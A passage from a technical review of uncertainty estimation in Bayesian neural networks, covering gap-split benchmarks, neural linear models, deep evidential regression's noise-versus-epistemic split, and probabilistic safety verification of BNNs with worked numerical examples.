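| Mean-field, tanh | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Full covariance, tanh | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |

The mean-field ReLU network scored −1,961.52 in the gap on naval. If its forecasts were as narrow there as on the random splits, a typical prediction missed by roughly 60 standard deviations. Mean-field inference did well on the random splits, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

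Foong, Li and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace did well on the random splits without failing catastrophically in the gaps. That understates its fall from 6.40 to −15.66 on naval. The full-covariance method's score fell far less there, but the method had fitted the random splits poorly, perhaps because it is hard to train. On the other seven datasets, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed about equally. A narrow uncertainty band does little harm if the network happens to predict the missing third well, as with the cubic that stays nearly flat across its gap.

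Foong, Li and colleagues did not run HMC on the real data, so the gap splits also lack the check that made the toy result convincing. A second experiment on naval partly makes up for this. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested active learning, in which the model selects its own training data. They started with five random rows out of 11,934, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the row with the highest predictive variance. For comparison, they also tried adding 50 rows at random.

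| Model | RMSE, rows chosen by uncertainty | RMSE, random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The outcomes were scaled so that always predicting the average gives an RMSE near 1. The one-layer mean-field network's RMSE was almost that high when it selected its own training data, and much lower when the data were selected at random. The naval rows form clusters, and the network selected none from the clusters closest to the centre, as one would expect from a model that cannot be uncertain there. With four layers, the two selection methods performed about equally well. The Gaussian process here is the infinitely wide version of the same network with exact inference, so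 its success suggests that the model was suitable and that the approximations caused the poor results.

### Networks with a Bayesian last layer

A neural linear model trains every layer except the last with non-Bayesian methods, then applies exact Bayesian linear regression to the output weights. The convexity proof does not apply to it because it keeps the covariances between those weights. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) tested several versions with two hidden layers of 50 units on 100 points from the noisy cubic task, with x in [−4, −2] and [2, 4].

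The outcome depended heavily on how they trained the earlier layers, which supply the features for the regression. To their surprise, the model with ordinary training seemed to do worse in the gap than a plain network with no Bayesian layer. They got the best-looking uncertainty band by training the features to maximise the evidence, $p(\mathcal{D})$, treating the noise level as uncertain and tuning the prior with an automated search.

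A version that also maximised the evidence but penalised large weights scored −12,294.53 on the gap splits of the naval dataset, with a standard error of 7,478, though its score of 8.58 on the random splits was among the best. The version with uncertain noise and a tuned prior scored −2.29 on the gap splits and 7.96 on the random splits. Exact inference for the last layer evidently does not protect a model if its features are wrong.

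The same experiments show that gap scores can be hard to interpret. Ober and Rasmussen also trained an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50 units, on gap splits that Foong supplied. It scored −12.06 on naval and −4.06 on energy. A network of the same size in the earlier study scored −885.51 and −67.81, though the two groups tuned their networks differently. Ober and Rasmussen's network beat linearised Laplace's published scores on both datasets, even though it had no epistemic uncertainty. So while a catastrophic score does reveal overconfidence, a decent score may only reflect a closer mean prediction or a larger noise estimate.

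Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, object to the use of log-likelihood here for that reason. They also explain that the features fail because training only fits them to the data, and a penalty on large weights discourages any further variety. If all the features behave alike in the gap, no combination of them can fit the data and still vary there. A workshop version of the study, *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020), compares two models on a cubic with a gap. Their test log-likelihoods were −2.587 and −2.581 on points from the same ranges as the training data. Only the model with the slightly worse score showed in-between uncertainty, so tuning the penalty by this score would select the wrong model.

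LUNA, the proposed remedy, trains several output layers on the same features and penalises them for having similar slopes. It then discards these layers and fits a Bayesian regression on the features, which now allow more varied functions. On a cubic with a gap in the training data, LUNA's uncertainty band resembled those of HMC and a Gaussian process, as did the bands from linearised Laplace and one type of ensemble. Dropout, mean-field inference and the standard neural linear model showed little uncertainty in the gap.

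Thakur and colleagues compared average epistemic uncertainty inside and outside six of the gaps in real data. For a gap in the amount of superplasticizer in concrete, it was 416% higher inside with LUNA, 119% higher with a Gaussian process and 11% higher with mean-field inference. The correct increase is unknown, and LUNA also had a larger prediction error in that gap than the Gaussian process, 10.13 against 8.01. For a gap in the number of rooms in the Boston housing data, all nine methods, including the Gaussian process, gave lower average uncertainty inside than outside. The middle third of one input may not be a meaningful gap when the rows have a dozen other inputs and resemble the training data in most of them. In a one-dimensional toy task, the designer can be sure that the gap is real.

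### Does the fault persist in newer work?

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, mean-field inference overestimates the variance for inputs like the training data. It underestimates the variance, as is commonly said, only for out-of-distribution inputs.

A small calculation reproduces both errors. The model is $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ plus noise of variance 1, with N(0, 1) priors on the weights, and all 100 observations have $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The data determine the sum of the weights well but provide no information about their difference. For a Gaussian posterior, the best mean-field fit gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known, which here is 1/101.

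| Input | Exact epistemic variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the training data | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.020 |

The mean-field variance is two times too large at the data and 100 times too small away from them. The overestimate at the data would grow if more weights affected the training outputs in the same way. The 2026 paper illustrates this with two neural networks of the same depth, with widths of 16 and 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the network of width 512 had much wider intervals. This agrees with the results of Foong, Burt and colleagues, whose deep networks were overconfident between the clusters and underconfident at them. The 2026 paper proves its claims only for linear models, so the evidence for current neural networks is suggestive.

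Other recent methods try to restore the missing covariances with little computation. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* builds each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts distributions on their entries instead of on the weights. Weights that share a factor then vary together, as $ac$ and $bc$ did above. For a layer of 100 by 100 weights and a rank of 5, the thin matrices have 1,000 entries instead of 10,000. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) combines variational inference with bagging, which repeats a fit on random resamples of the data. Each fit can treat the weights as independent, but the centres of their distributions shift together from one resample to the next, so the combined distribution has covariances. Fan and colleagues prove that these covariances approach the correct values as the amount of data grows.

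That guarantee is less helpful in a gap, where no resample contains any data. Restoring covariances removes the obstacle in the one-layer proof, but the neural linear models had exact covariances in their last layer, and several still failed on the energy and naval datasets.

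## Can a toy task show whether a method separates noise from lack of knowledge?

In most of the inference experiments so far, the researchers gave the network the true noise level. With real measurements, a method must learn the noise from the same data as the curve. In *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, Yi and Bessa (2025) tested a method for separating noise from lack of knowledge on 16 real datasets. They warned that these datasets can only be used to judge the predicted mean and the total uncertainty, because the true noise is unknown.

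In a toy task, the experimenter sets the noise at every input and can, for example, add a lot where the curve is simple and almost none where it is complicated. A method that separates noise from lack of knowledge should recover the noise level wherever there are enough data.

### One network with four outputs

Deep evidential regression promises both estimates from one pass through one network. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, designed it as a faster alternative to BNNs. Its weights have single values, and the distribution is placed on the output instead. For each input, the network produces four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a range of possible means $\mu$ and noise variances $\sigma^2$:

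$$\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\; \sigma^2/\nu).$$

Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown variance because it allows only positive values. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two parts of the variance are

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

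This is the same split as for sampled networks, except that a formula replaces the samples. The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by $\nu$, just as the average of $\nu$ measurements has a variance $\nu$ times smaller than that of one measurement. But $\nu$ is an output of the network, not a count of real data points, so training has to make it large where data are plentiful and small where they are missing.

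Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the outcome, which is a bell curve with heavier tails. The loss for one training point is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{St}\!\left(y;\; \gamma,\; \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\; 2\alpha\right) + \lambda\, |y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha).$$

The three quantities after $y$ are the t-distribution's centre, squared width and degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are. The first term of the loss rewards a good fit. The second, the regulariser, has weight $\lambda$ and penalises high values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ in proportion to the error.

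### A plot that depends on one constant

Amini and colleagues first tried the method on the cubic. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on inputs from [−4, 4], with noise written as N(0, 3), and plotted the results on [−6, 6]. They call their set-up identical to the one in the two earlier cubic papers, but those papers used one hidden layer and 20 points, and the batch size of 128 suggests that Amini and colleagues used much more data. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the epistemic band was narrow within the range of the training points and widened outside it.

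Their appendix repeats the experiment with other values of $\lambda$. The uncertainty outside the data grows as $\lambda$ rises and shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ falls. They call 0.01 a good choice for this problem, and they used 0.1 for a later task with photographs.

So the convincing plot depends on a tuned constant that is hard to choose from the training data. No training point lies beyond x = 4, so two values of $\lambda$ can fit the points about equally well and give very different bands at x = 6. The width of a BNN's band there also depends on its prior, which is an assumption, but one can draw curves from the prior and check whether they look plausible. It is much harder to say what belief about the curve corresponds to $\lambda$ = 0.01.

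Amini and colleagues list tuning $\lambda$ as one of the method's main limitations. In their response to reviewers, they agree that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the data and rely on experiments to show that it usually occurs.

### Two splits that fit equally well

The network has four outputs, but its forecast is a t-distribution, which has only three parameters. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that different outputs can therefore give exactly the same forecast. The table compares two invented sets of outputs, both with $\alpha$ = 3, for a cubic whose true noise variance is 9.

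| | $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Squared width of the forecast | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | $2\nu + \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 9 | 18 | 6.67 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| Setting B | 1/9 | 2 | 6.67 | 1 | 9 | 3.2 |

Setting A has the right noise level. Setting B attributes most of the same scatter to lack of knowledge. The first term of the loss is the same for both, so only the regulariser differs, and it is lower for B unless the error is exactly zero. Noisy outcomes always leave some error, even if the predicted curve is perfect. With a typical error of 2.4 and $\lambda$ = 0.01, the loss is about 0.4 higher per point for A. Reducing $\nu$ further keeps lowering the loss until the aleatoric part disappears and the epistemic part is 10.

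Training usually stops before it gets that far. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starts on 1,000 points from the cubic, with a noise standard deviation of 3 and $\lambda$ = 0.01. The networks showed the familiar growth in epistemic uncertainty outside the data, but their average noise estimate peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, so the networks got the overall spread about right but divided it incorrectly between noise and epistemic uncertainty.

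They also found that $\alpha$ settled near 2 inside the training range. If it was near 2 at the peak, these figures imply an epistemic standard deviation of about 4 there. A cubic polynomial fitted to 1,000 such points has an epistemic standard deviation between about 0.14 and 0.4. That many points determine the curve well, so the network's estimate is far too large.

The regulariser pushes $\nu$ down faster where the error is larger, and Meinert and colleagues found that errors in the first few passes over the data largely determine how small $\nu$ becomes. They conclude that the epistemic estimate mostly measures how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. On a cubic, an untrained network is furthest from the truth at the two ends of the range. This may be why the plot looks sensible, with a band that widens towards the ends and beyond them. If so, a curve that is steep in the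 middle and flat at the ends would be a harder test.

Constant noise also hides a fault in the regulariser. Meinert and colleagues made a second task, a flat line with one very narrow pulse in the middle and noise ten times larger on the right than on the left. The network cannot fit the pulse, so epistemic uncertainty should be high there and about equal on both sides. With the original loss it was lopsided, because larger noise produces larger errors, which make the regulariser lower $\nu$. Dividing the error by the predicted width in the loss made the estimate symmetric, but it made no significant difference on the ordinary cubic, where the noise is the same everywhere.

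Amini and colleagues had already tried a similar correction. A reviewer suspected that their method confused the two kinds of uncertainty, so they added an experiment on a cubic with noise that increases towards the middle, and divided the error by the predicted standard deviation. The two estimates looked separate in the plots. But this experiment used a different regulariser from their main experiments, so it isn't evidence that the loss they recommend separates them.

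The method's good results on real data also don't show whether it separates noise from lack of knowledge. Its log-likelihood was the best or statistically tied for the best on nine UCI datasets, but log-likelihood depends only on the total uncertainty. When estimating distance from photographs, the method had a calibration error of 0.033, against 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Meinert and colleagues repeated this task and found that the epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the whole t-distribution. An ordinary network trained to output a mean and a variance could also distinguish unfamiliar photographs by its variance alone.

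### What should the epistemic estimate equal?

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a reference for epistemic uncertainty that a simulation can compute. It is the spread of predictions at each input across many ordinary networks, each trained on a different training set drawn from the same process. They also proved that the best outputs for evidential regression are not unique without a regulariser, as in the table above.

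Jürgens and colleagues also studied regularisers that pull the output towards a fixed, very uncertain distribution. With these regularisers, $\lambda$ determines the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points. The theorem is fairly weak because it shows only that some value of $\lambda$ gives the wrong answer at some input, and the regulariser of Amini and colleagues has a different form. The simulation is stronger evidence. On a classification task with one input, the estimates stayed far from a reference built from 100 training sets for all six values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5. Jürgens and colleagues report that a regression simulation also agreed with their theory.

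*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses a separate problem from the ambiguous split. It shows that the network stops learning from points where its uncertainty is very high, and adds a term to the loss to correct this. Both groups of critics, which share an author, accept that the estimates can still rank inputs usefully. Someone who only wants to send the most doubtful cases to a person may not need the size of the uncertainty to be right.

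### When error passes for noise

Methods that learn the noise in more conventional ways have a related problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, demonstrated it on a task with one input between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, x^4).$$

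The noise variance is $x^4$, so the standard deviation is only 0.01 at x = 0.1 but 1 at x = 1. The curve is hard to fit where the noise is low, because it goes through more than seven full waves before x = 0.4 and is smooth after that. A method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty should find little noise and much epistemic uncertainty on the left, and the opposite on the right.

An ensemble of ten networks, each with a mean and a variance as outputs, got the left side wrong. Its mean missed the waves, its noise estimate was far too high, and its epistemic estimate stayed low. If the predicted mean is $\hat f(x)$ and the true curve is $f(x)$, the variance output learns, on average,

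$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

A network that misses the curve by 0.5 at x = 0.1 will therefore tend to predict a noise standard deviation of about 0.5, fifty times the true value. The epistemic estimate doesn't reveal the mistake because it measures only how much the ten networks disagree, and they all miss the waves in much the same way.

Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours simpler functions. A shortage of data must also contribute. Almost four of the waves lie below x = 0.04, where their input distribution places only about 1% of the inputs, or about five of the 500 points. No method could reliably recover the curve from so few points, so a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty would have been correct.

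They also argue that each method captures only part of the variance in its predictions. A trained network depends on its data $D$ and on its random seed $s$, and the total variance of its prediction is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_s(\hat f \mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{from the seed}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat f \mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{from the data}}.$$

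An ensemble trains every member on the same data, so the disagreement among its members leaves out the variation that comes from drawing a different dataset. To measure both this and the variation between training runs, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The first row of the table gives this reference measurement, and all values are averages over the test inputs.

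| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Error in noise standard deviation, 100 points | Error in noise standard deviation, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
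| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.308 | 0.152 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.800 | 0.187 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 7.870 | 1.936 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.751 | 0.967 |

With 100 points, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance was about a sixth of the reference's. Its average bias was 0.147, and the square of that, 0.022, is three times its epistemic variance. With 500 points, deep evidential regression matched the reference's average variance, but its noise estimate was worse than with 100 points.

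With 100 points, the average epistemic estimates of three of the eight methods exceed the reference, so the averages do not support Jiménez and colleagues' claim that all the methods fall systematically below it. The HMC result probably reflects poor sampling more than the exact posterior. Its average error of 7.87 in the noise is extreme when the true standard deviation never exceeds 1, and Jiménez and colleagues drew only 200 samples from a network with four hidden layers of 100 units. Yao and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations on a much smaller network.

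They then looked for the same pattern in 1.2 million records of New York taxi journeys. They split the records into 100 separate sets of 12,067, which stood in for fresh datasets, and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave 0.0083, close to the seed's contribution and about two thirds of the total. Its average noise variance, 0.1222, was almost the same as the value they treated as true. But that value came from similar networks trained on all the records, so the comparison would not reveal any error common to both.

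Yi and Bessa try to prevent the confusion by learning the mean and the noise separately:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict the mean.
2. Keep the mean fixed and train a second network to predict the squared errors around it. Its output is the noise variance.
3. Keep the noise variance fixed and train a BNN, which gives a new mean and the epistemic uncertainty.

Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, although one repetition was enough on all their datasets. To test the noise estimates on something harder than a curve, they simulated the deformation of materials with random internal structure. They could repeat the simulation for the same input as often as they liked, which gave them a good estimate of the true noise. They scored each method by the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true noise distributions. Their method was about as accurate as the best network trained only to predict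 a mean and a variance, and it improved on a BNN that learned everything at once. The distance for deep evidential regression was so large that part of its curve was outside the plot's range.

Step 2 is the weak point because it assumes that the error in the mean is small and disappears as data accumulate. On the left of the sine task by Jiménez and colleagues, the first network would miss the waves and the second would learn the resulting errors as noise. The BNN would then start from a noise level high enough to account for those errors. Repeating the steps helps only if the BNN finds a better curve despite that starting noise level.

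### Why noise is easier to check

A benchmark in Klein (2025), *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, uses the curve sin(x) + 0.05x and three kinds of region. Some regions have dense data with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, others have half as many points and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the rest have no data. Klein used it to compare 27 activation functions in a BNN with two hidden layers of 50 units, sampled with NUTS.

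The noise score is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true standard deviations. For the ReLU network it was 0.0027, so a typical error was about 0.05. That error is as large as the noise in the quieter regions, but it could easily be missed in a plot of the total uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty has no equivalent true value, so Klein used two proxies. One is the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the sparsity of the training data. The other is the AUROC, the probability that a random point in a gap gets a higher epistemic estimate than a random point among the data.

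| Activation | Mean squared error of the noise estimate | Correlation with sparsity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanhshrink | 0.0029 | 0.97 | 0.914 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0030 | 0.47 | 0.982 |
| GELU | 0.0027 | 0.04 | 0.985 |
| Cosine | 0.0057 | 0.70 | 0.999 |

Tanhshrink had the highest correlation of all 27, but Klein points out that its plot clearly shows too little uncertainty in the gaps. GELU had almost no correlation but a high AUROC. Neither proxy depends on the size of the epistemic uncertainty, so both scores would be the same if every epistemic standard deviation were ten times smaller.

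The program that generates a toy dataset sets the noise but not the epistemic uncertainty, which also depends on what someone assumes and which data they have seen. A simulation can still provide several targets for epistemic uncertainty, but these differ from one another even in a very simple model.

Suppose an unknown number $w$ has an N(0, 1) prior, and we measure it once, with noise variance 1, and get $y$. The posterior mean is $y/2$ and the posterior variance is 1/2. Over repeated measurements, the estimate $y/2$ has a variance of 1/4 and an average of $w/2$, so its bias is $-w/2$.

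| True value of $w$ | Exact posterior variance | Variance of the estimate over repeated datasets | Average squared error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The variance over repeated datasets, the kind of reference Jürgens and colleagues use, leaves out the bias. The exact posterior accounts for it, because the squared error averages 0.5 if $w$ varies as the prior assumes. This partly answers the complaint by Jiménez and colleagues that epistemic estimates ignore bias. But the property holds only on average, so it doesn't help when the true value is as unusual as $w$ = 3, and an approximate posterior may not have it at all.

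The targets differ most where there are no data. Without a measurement, the estimate of $w$ is always 0, so its variance over repeated datasets is 0, while the posterior variance is 1. Networks retrained from random starts would still disagree somewhat in a gap, but the amount depends on their initialisation and training. A BNN with a correctly wide band there could therefore look far too uncertain compared with such a reference.

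## How is a Bayesian neural network verified on the cubic task?

Verifying an ordinary network means proving that every input in a region gives an output in a safe set. Even a thorough test can miss an input that fails. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A strong search, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no small change to an image of an eight that would mislead the network. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

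A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units is easy to verify. Its output is a chain of straight segments, so the highest and lowest values on an interval lie at the ends of the interval or at a kink. With 128 units, there are at most 130 points to check. With many inputs, the number of linear pieces can grow enormously. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Complete verifiers give an exact answer but may take a very long time. Incomplete verifiers quickly compute bounds on the output, but these can be too loose to prove a property that is true.

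A BNN is hard to verify even with one input because its posterior covers infinitely many networks. With Gaussian weights, a few of these networks will produce outputs outside almost any range, so it is more useful to measure how much of the posterior is safe.

### Probabilistic safety

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a way to answer this question and illustrated it on the noisy cubic task. For a region of inputs $T$ and a safe set of outputs $S$, they define probabilistic safety as

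$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\bigl(f(x; w) \in S \text{ for every } x \in T\bigr).$$

In the first example, $T$ is the interval [−0.2, 0.2] and $S$ is [−5, 5]. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has outputs between −5 and 5 for every input in $T$. The posterior here is a mean-field approximation, so a certificate applies to that approximation.

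The definition does not refer to the true curve, so a badly fitted network could pass. A good fit should pass easily, because the true curve stays within 0.008 of zero on this interval. The definition also leaves out the noise, because the property concerns the function and not new measurements. Even if the function were known exactly, noise would put about 2.5% of new outcomes at x = 0 outside [−5, 5] if the 5 in the paper's N(0, 5) is a variance, and about 32% if it is a standard deviation.

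Probabilistic safety is stronger than the claim that each single input is probably safe. Suppose a posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, and each one leaves the safe range on a different tenth of $T$. At any given input, nine of the ten networks are safe, so the probability of a safe output is 90%. But no network is safe on the whole region, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. In general,

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) \;\le\; \min_{x \in T}\, \Pr_{w}\bigl(f(x; w) \in S\bigr).$$

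A proof that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.9 therefore also proves that each input in $T$ is safe with probability at least 0.9, but the reverse does not hold. The stronger property matters when someone samples one network and uses it on many inputs, or when an adversary can inspect the sampled network and then choose the worst input in $T$.

### From safe outputs to safe weights

The method turns this question about outputs into one about weights. Let $H$ be the set of all weight settings whose networks are safe on the whole of $T$. Probabilistic safety is the posterior probability of $H$. Nobody can describe $H$ exactly for a network of useful size, but any part of it gives a lower bound. The 2020 algorithm collects parts in the shape of boxes:

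1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Put an interval around each weight. Together, the intervals form a box with one dimension per weight, and every point in the box is a network.
3. Pass the input region and the weight intervals through the layers together. The result is an output range that is guaranteed to contain the output of every network in the box at every input in $T$.
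4. Keep the box if this output range lies inside $S$, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat many times, then merge overlapping boxes so that no weights count twice.
6. Add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes.

The last step is simple because the mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent Gaussians. Let weight $j$ have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and let box $i$ run from $l_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$ in that weight's dimension. With $M$ boxes that do not overlap,

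$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \prod_{j} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $z$. The bracket is the probability that one weight lands in its interval, the product is the probability that all of them do, and the sum runs over the boxes. If a posterior has dependent weights, Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by sampling. That estimate has a sampling error of its own, so the bound no longer holds with certainty.

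The sum can't exceed $P_{\text{safe}}$, because every network in every box is safe and no network counts twice. It can be lower than $P_{\text{safe}}$ because the boxes may not cover all the safe weights, or because the output range in step 3 may be so wide that the algorithm discards a safe box. A result of 0 therefore doesn't show that the BNN is unsafe. The random draws in step 1 affect how close the bound is to $P_{\text{safe}}$, but not whether it is valid.

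### A network with two weights

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a network small enough for its safe weights to fit on a flat drawing:

$$f(x; w) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_2 \max(0,\, w_1 x)\bigr).$$

Both weights have N(0, 1) distributions, the only input is x = 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. The network is unsafe only if both weights are positive and their product is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.052, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.948.

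The table builds up a lower bound from five hand-picked boxes, which touch but do not overlap.

| Interval for $w_1$ | Interval for $w_2$ | Why every network in the box is safe | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 | The output is at most 1 × 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| −3 to 0 | 1 to 3 | The inner unit outputs 0 | 0.078 | 0.784 |
| 1 to 3 | −3 to 0 | The outer unit outputs 0 | 0.078 | 0.862 |
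| 0 to 1/3 | 1 to 3 | The output is at most 1/3 × 3 | 0.021 | 0.883 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 1/3 | The output is at most 3 × 1/3 | 0.021 | 0.904 |

The boxes prove that at least 90.4% of the posterior is safe. Most of the missing 4.4 percentage points lie along the curved edge of the safe set, where only smaller and smaller boxes would fit. The algorithm would need more boxes than were used here, because it centres them on random draws instead of choosing them to fit the safe set.

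Random boxes usually overlap, and two overlapping boxes rarely form a larger box. The simplest remedy uses the fact that the overlap of two boxes is itself a box:

$$P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B).$$

With many boxes, the exact formula needs a term for every combination that overlaps. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid this by using Bonferroni's inequalities to cut the formula short at a point where it still gives a bound. For example, adding the probabilities of all the boxes and subtracting those of all the pairwise overlaps gives a lower bound on the exact value.

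Batten and colleagues found that the code released with the 2020 paper handles this step incorrectly. It merges the intervals for each weight separately and then multiplies the probabilities of the merged intervals. Suppose the two-weight network has two safe boxes, one with $w_1$ from −3 to 0 and $w_2$ from 0 to 3, and the other with $w_1$ from 0 to 3 and $w_2$ from −3 to 0. Their probabilities add up to 0.497. The code would merge the intervals into −3 to 3 for each weight and return 0.995, which is higher than the true value of 0.948 because the merged box includes the unsafe networks within that range.

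Batten and colleagues concluded that the method is correct but that the published values are much too high. The error probably affects the cubic results too, so the published bounds are better evidence of how the method behaves than of how safe that BNN was.

### Bounding the output of a whole box

Step 3 of the algorithm needs an output range for infinitely many networks at once. Wicker and colleagues offer two methods for finding it. The simpler one, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with an interval. Suppose a hidden unit contributes $v \max(0, ux + b)$ to the output, where the input $x$ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and the box allows $u$ in [1, 2], $b$ in [0.1, 0.3] and $v$ in [−1, 3].

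1. Multiply $u$ by $x$. The product of two intervals always takes its extreme values where both factors are at an end. The four such products are −0.2, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.4, so the result is [−0.4, 0.4].
2. Add $b$, which gives [−0.3, 0.7].
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends, which gives [0, 0.7]. This works because a ReLU never decreases.
4. Multiply by $v$. The four products of the ends are 0, 0, −0.7 and 2.1, so the unit contributes something in [−0.7, 2.1].

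These bounds are exact for one unit. For example, the upper bound is reached when $u$ is 2, $b$ is 0.3, $v$ is 3 and $x$ is 0.2. For a layer of 128 units, the method sums the 128 lower bounds and the 128 upper bounds separately, then passes the resulting interval to the next layer if there is one. For an ordinary network with fixed weights, the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, according to Gowal and colleagues.

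The bounds become loose when the same quantity appears more than once. Consider

$$\max(0,\, x + 1) - \max(0,\, x + 1), \qquad x \in [-0.2,\, 0.2].$$

The answer is always 0. But interval propagation uses only the range of each term, [0.8, 1.2], and ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. Its lower bound is therefore 0.8 − 1.2 and its upper bound is 1.2 − 0.8, which gives [−0.4, 0.4]. This happens throughout a real network, where all the hidden units share an input and many of their contributions cancel. The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the input region and checking each half separately, which here gives [−0.2, 0.2] for each half. Splitting takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of every input in a ten-dimensional region produces 1,024 pieces.

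Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared input by bounding each unit's output between two linear functions of $x$ and combining these functions before computing the largest and smallest values. On this interval $x + 1$ is always positive, so both bounds are $x + 1$. Subtracting $x + 1$ from $x + 1$ gives exactly 0.

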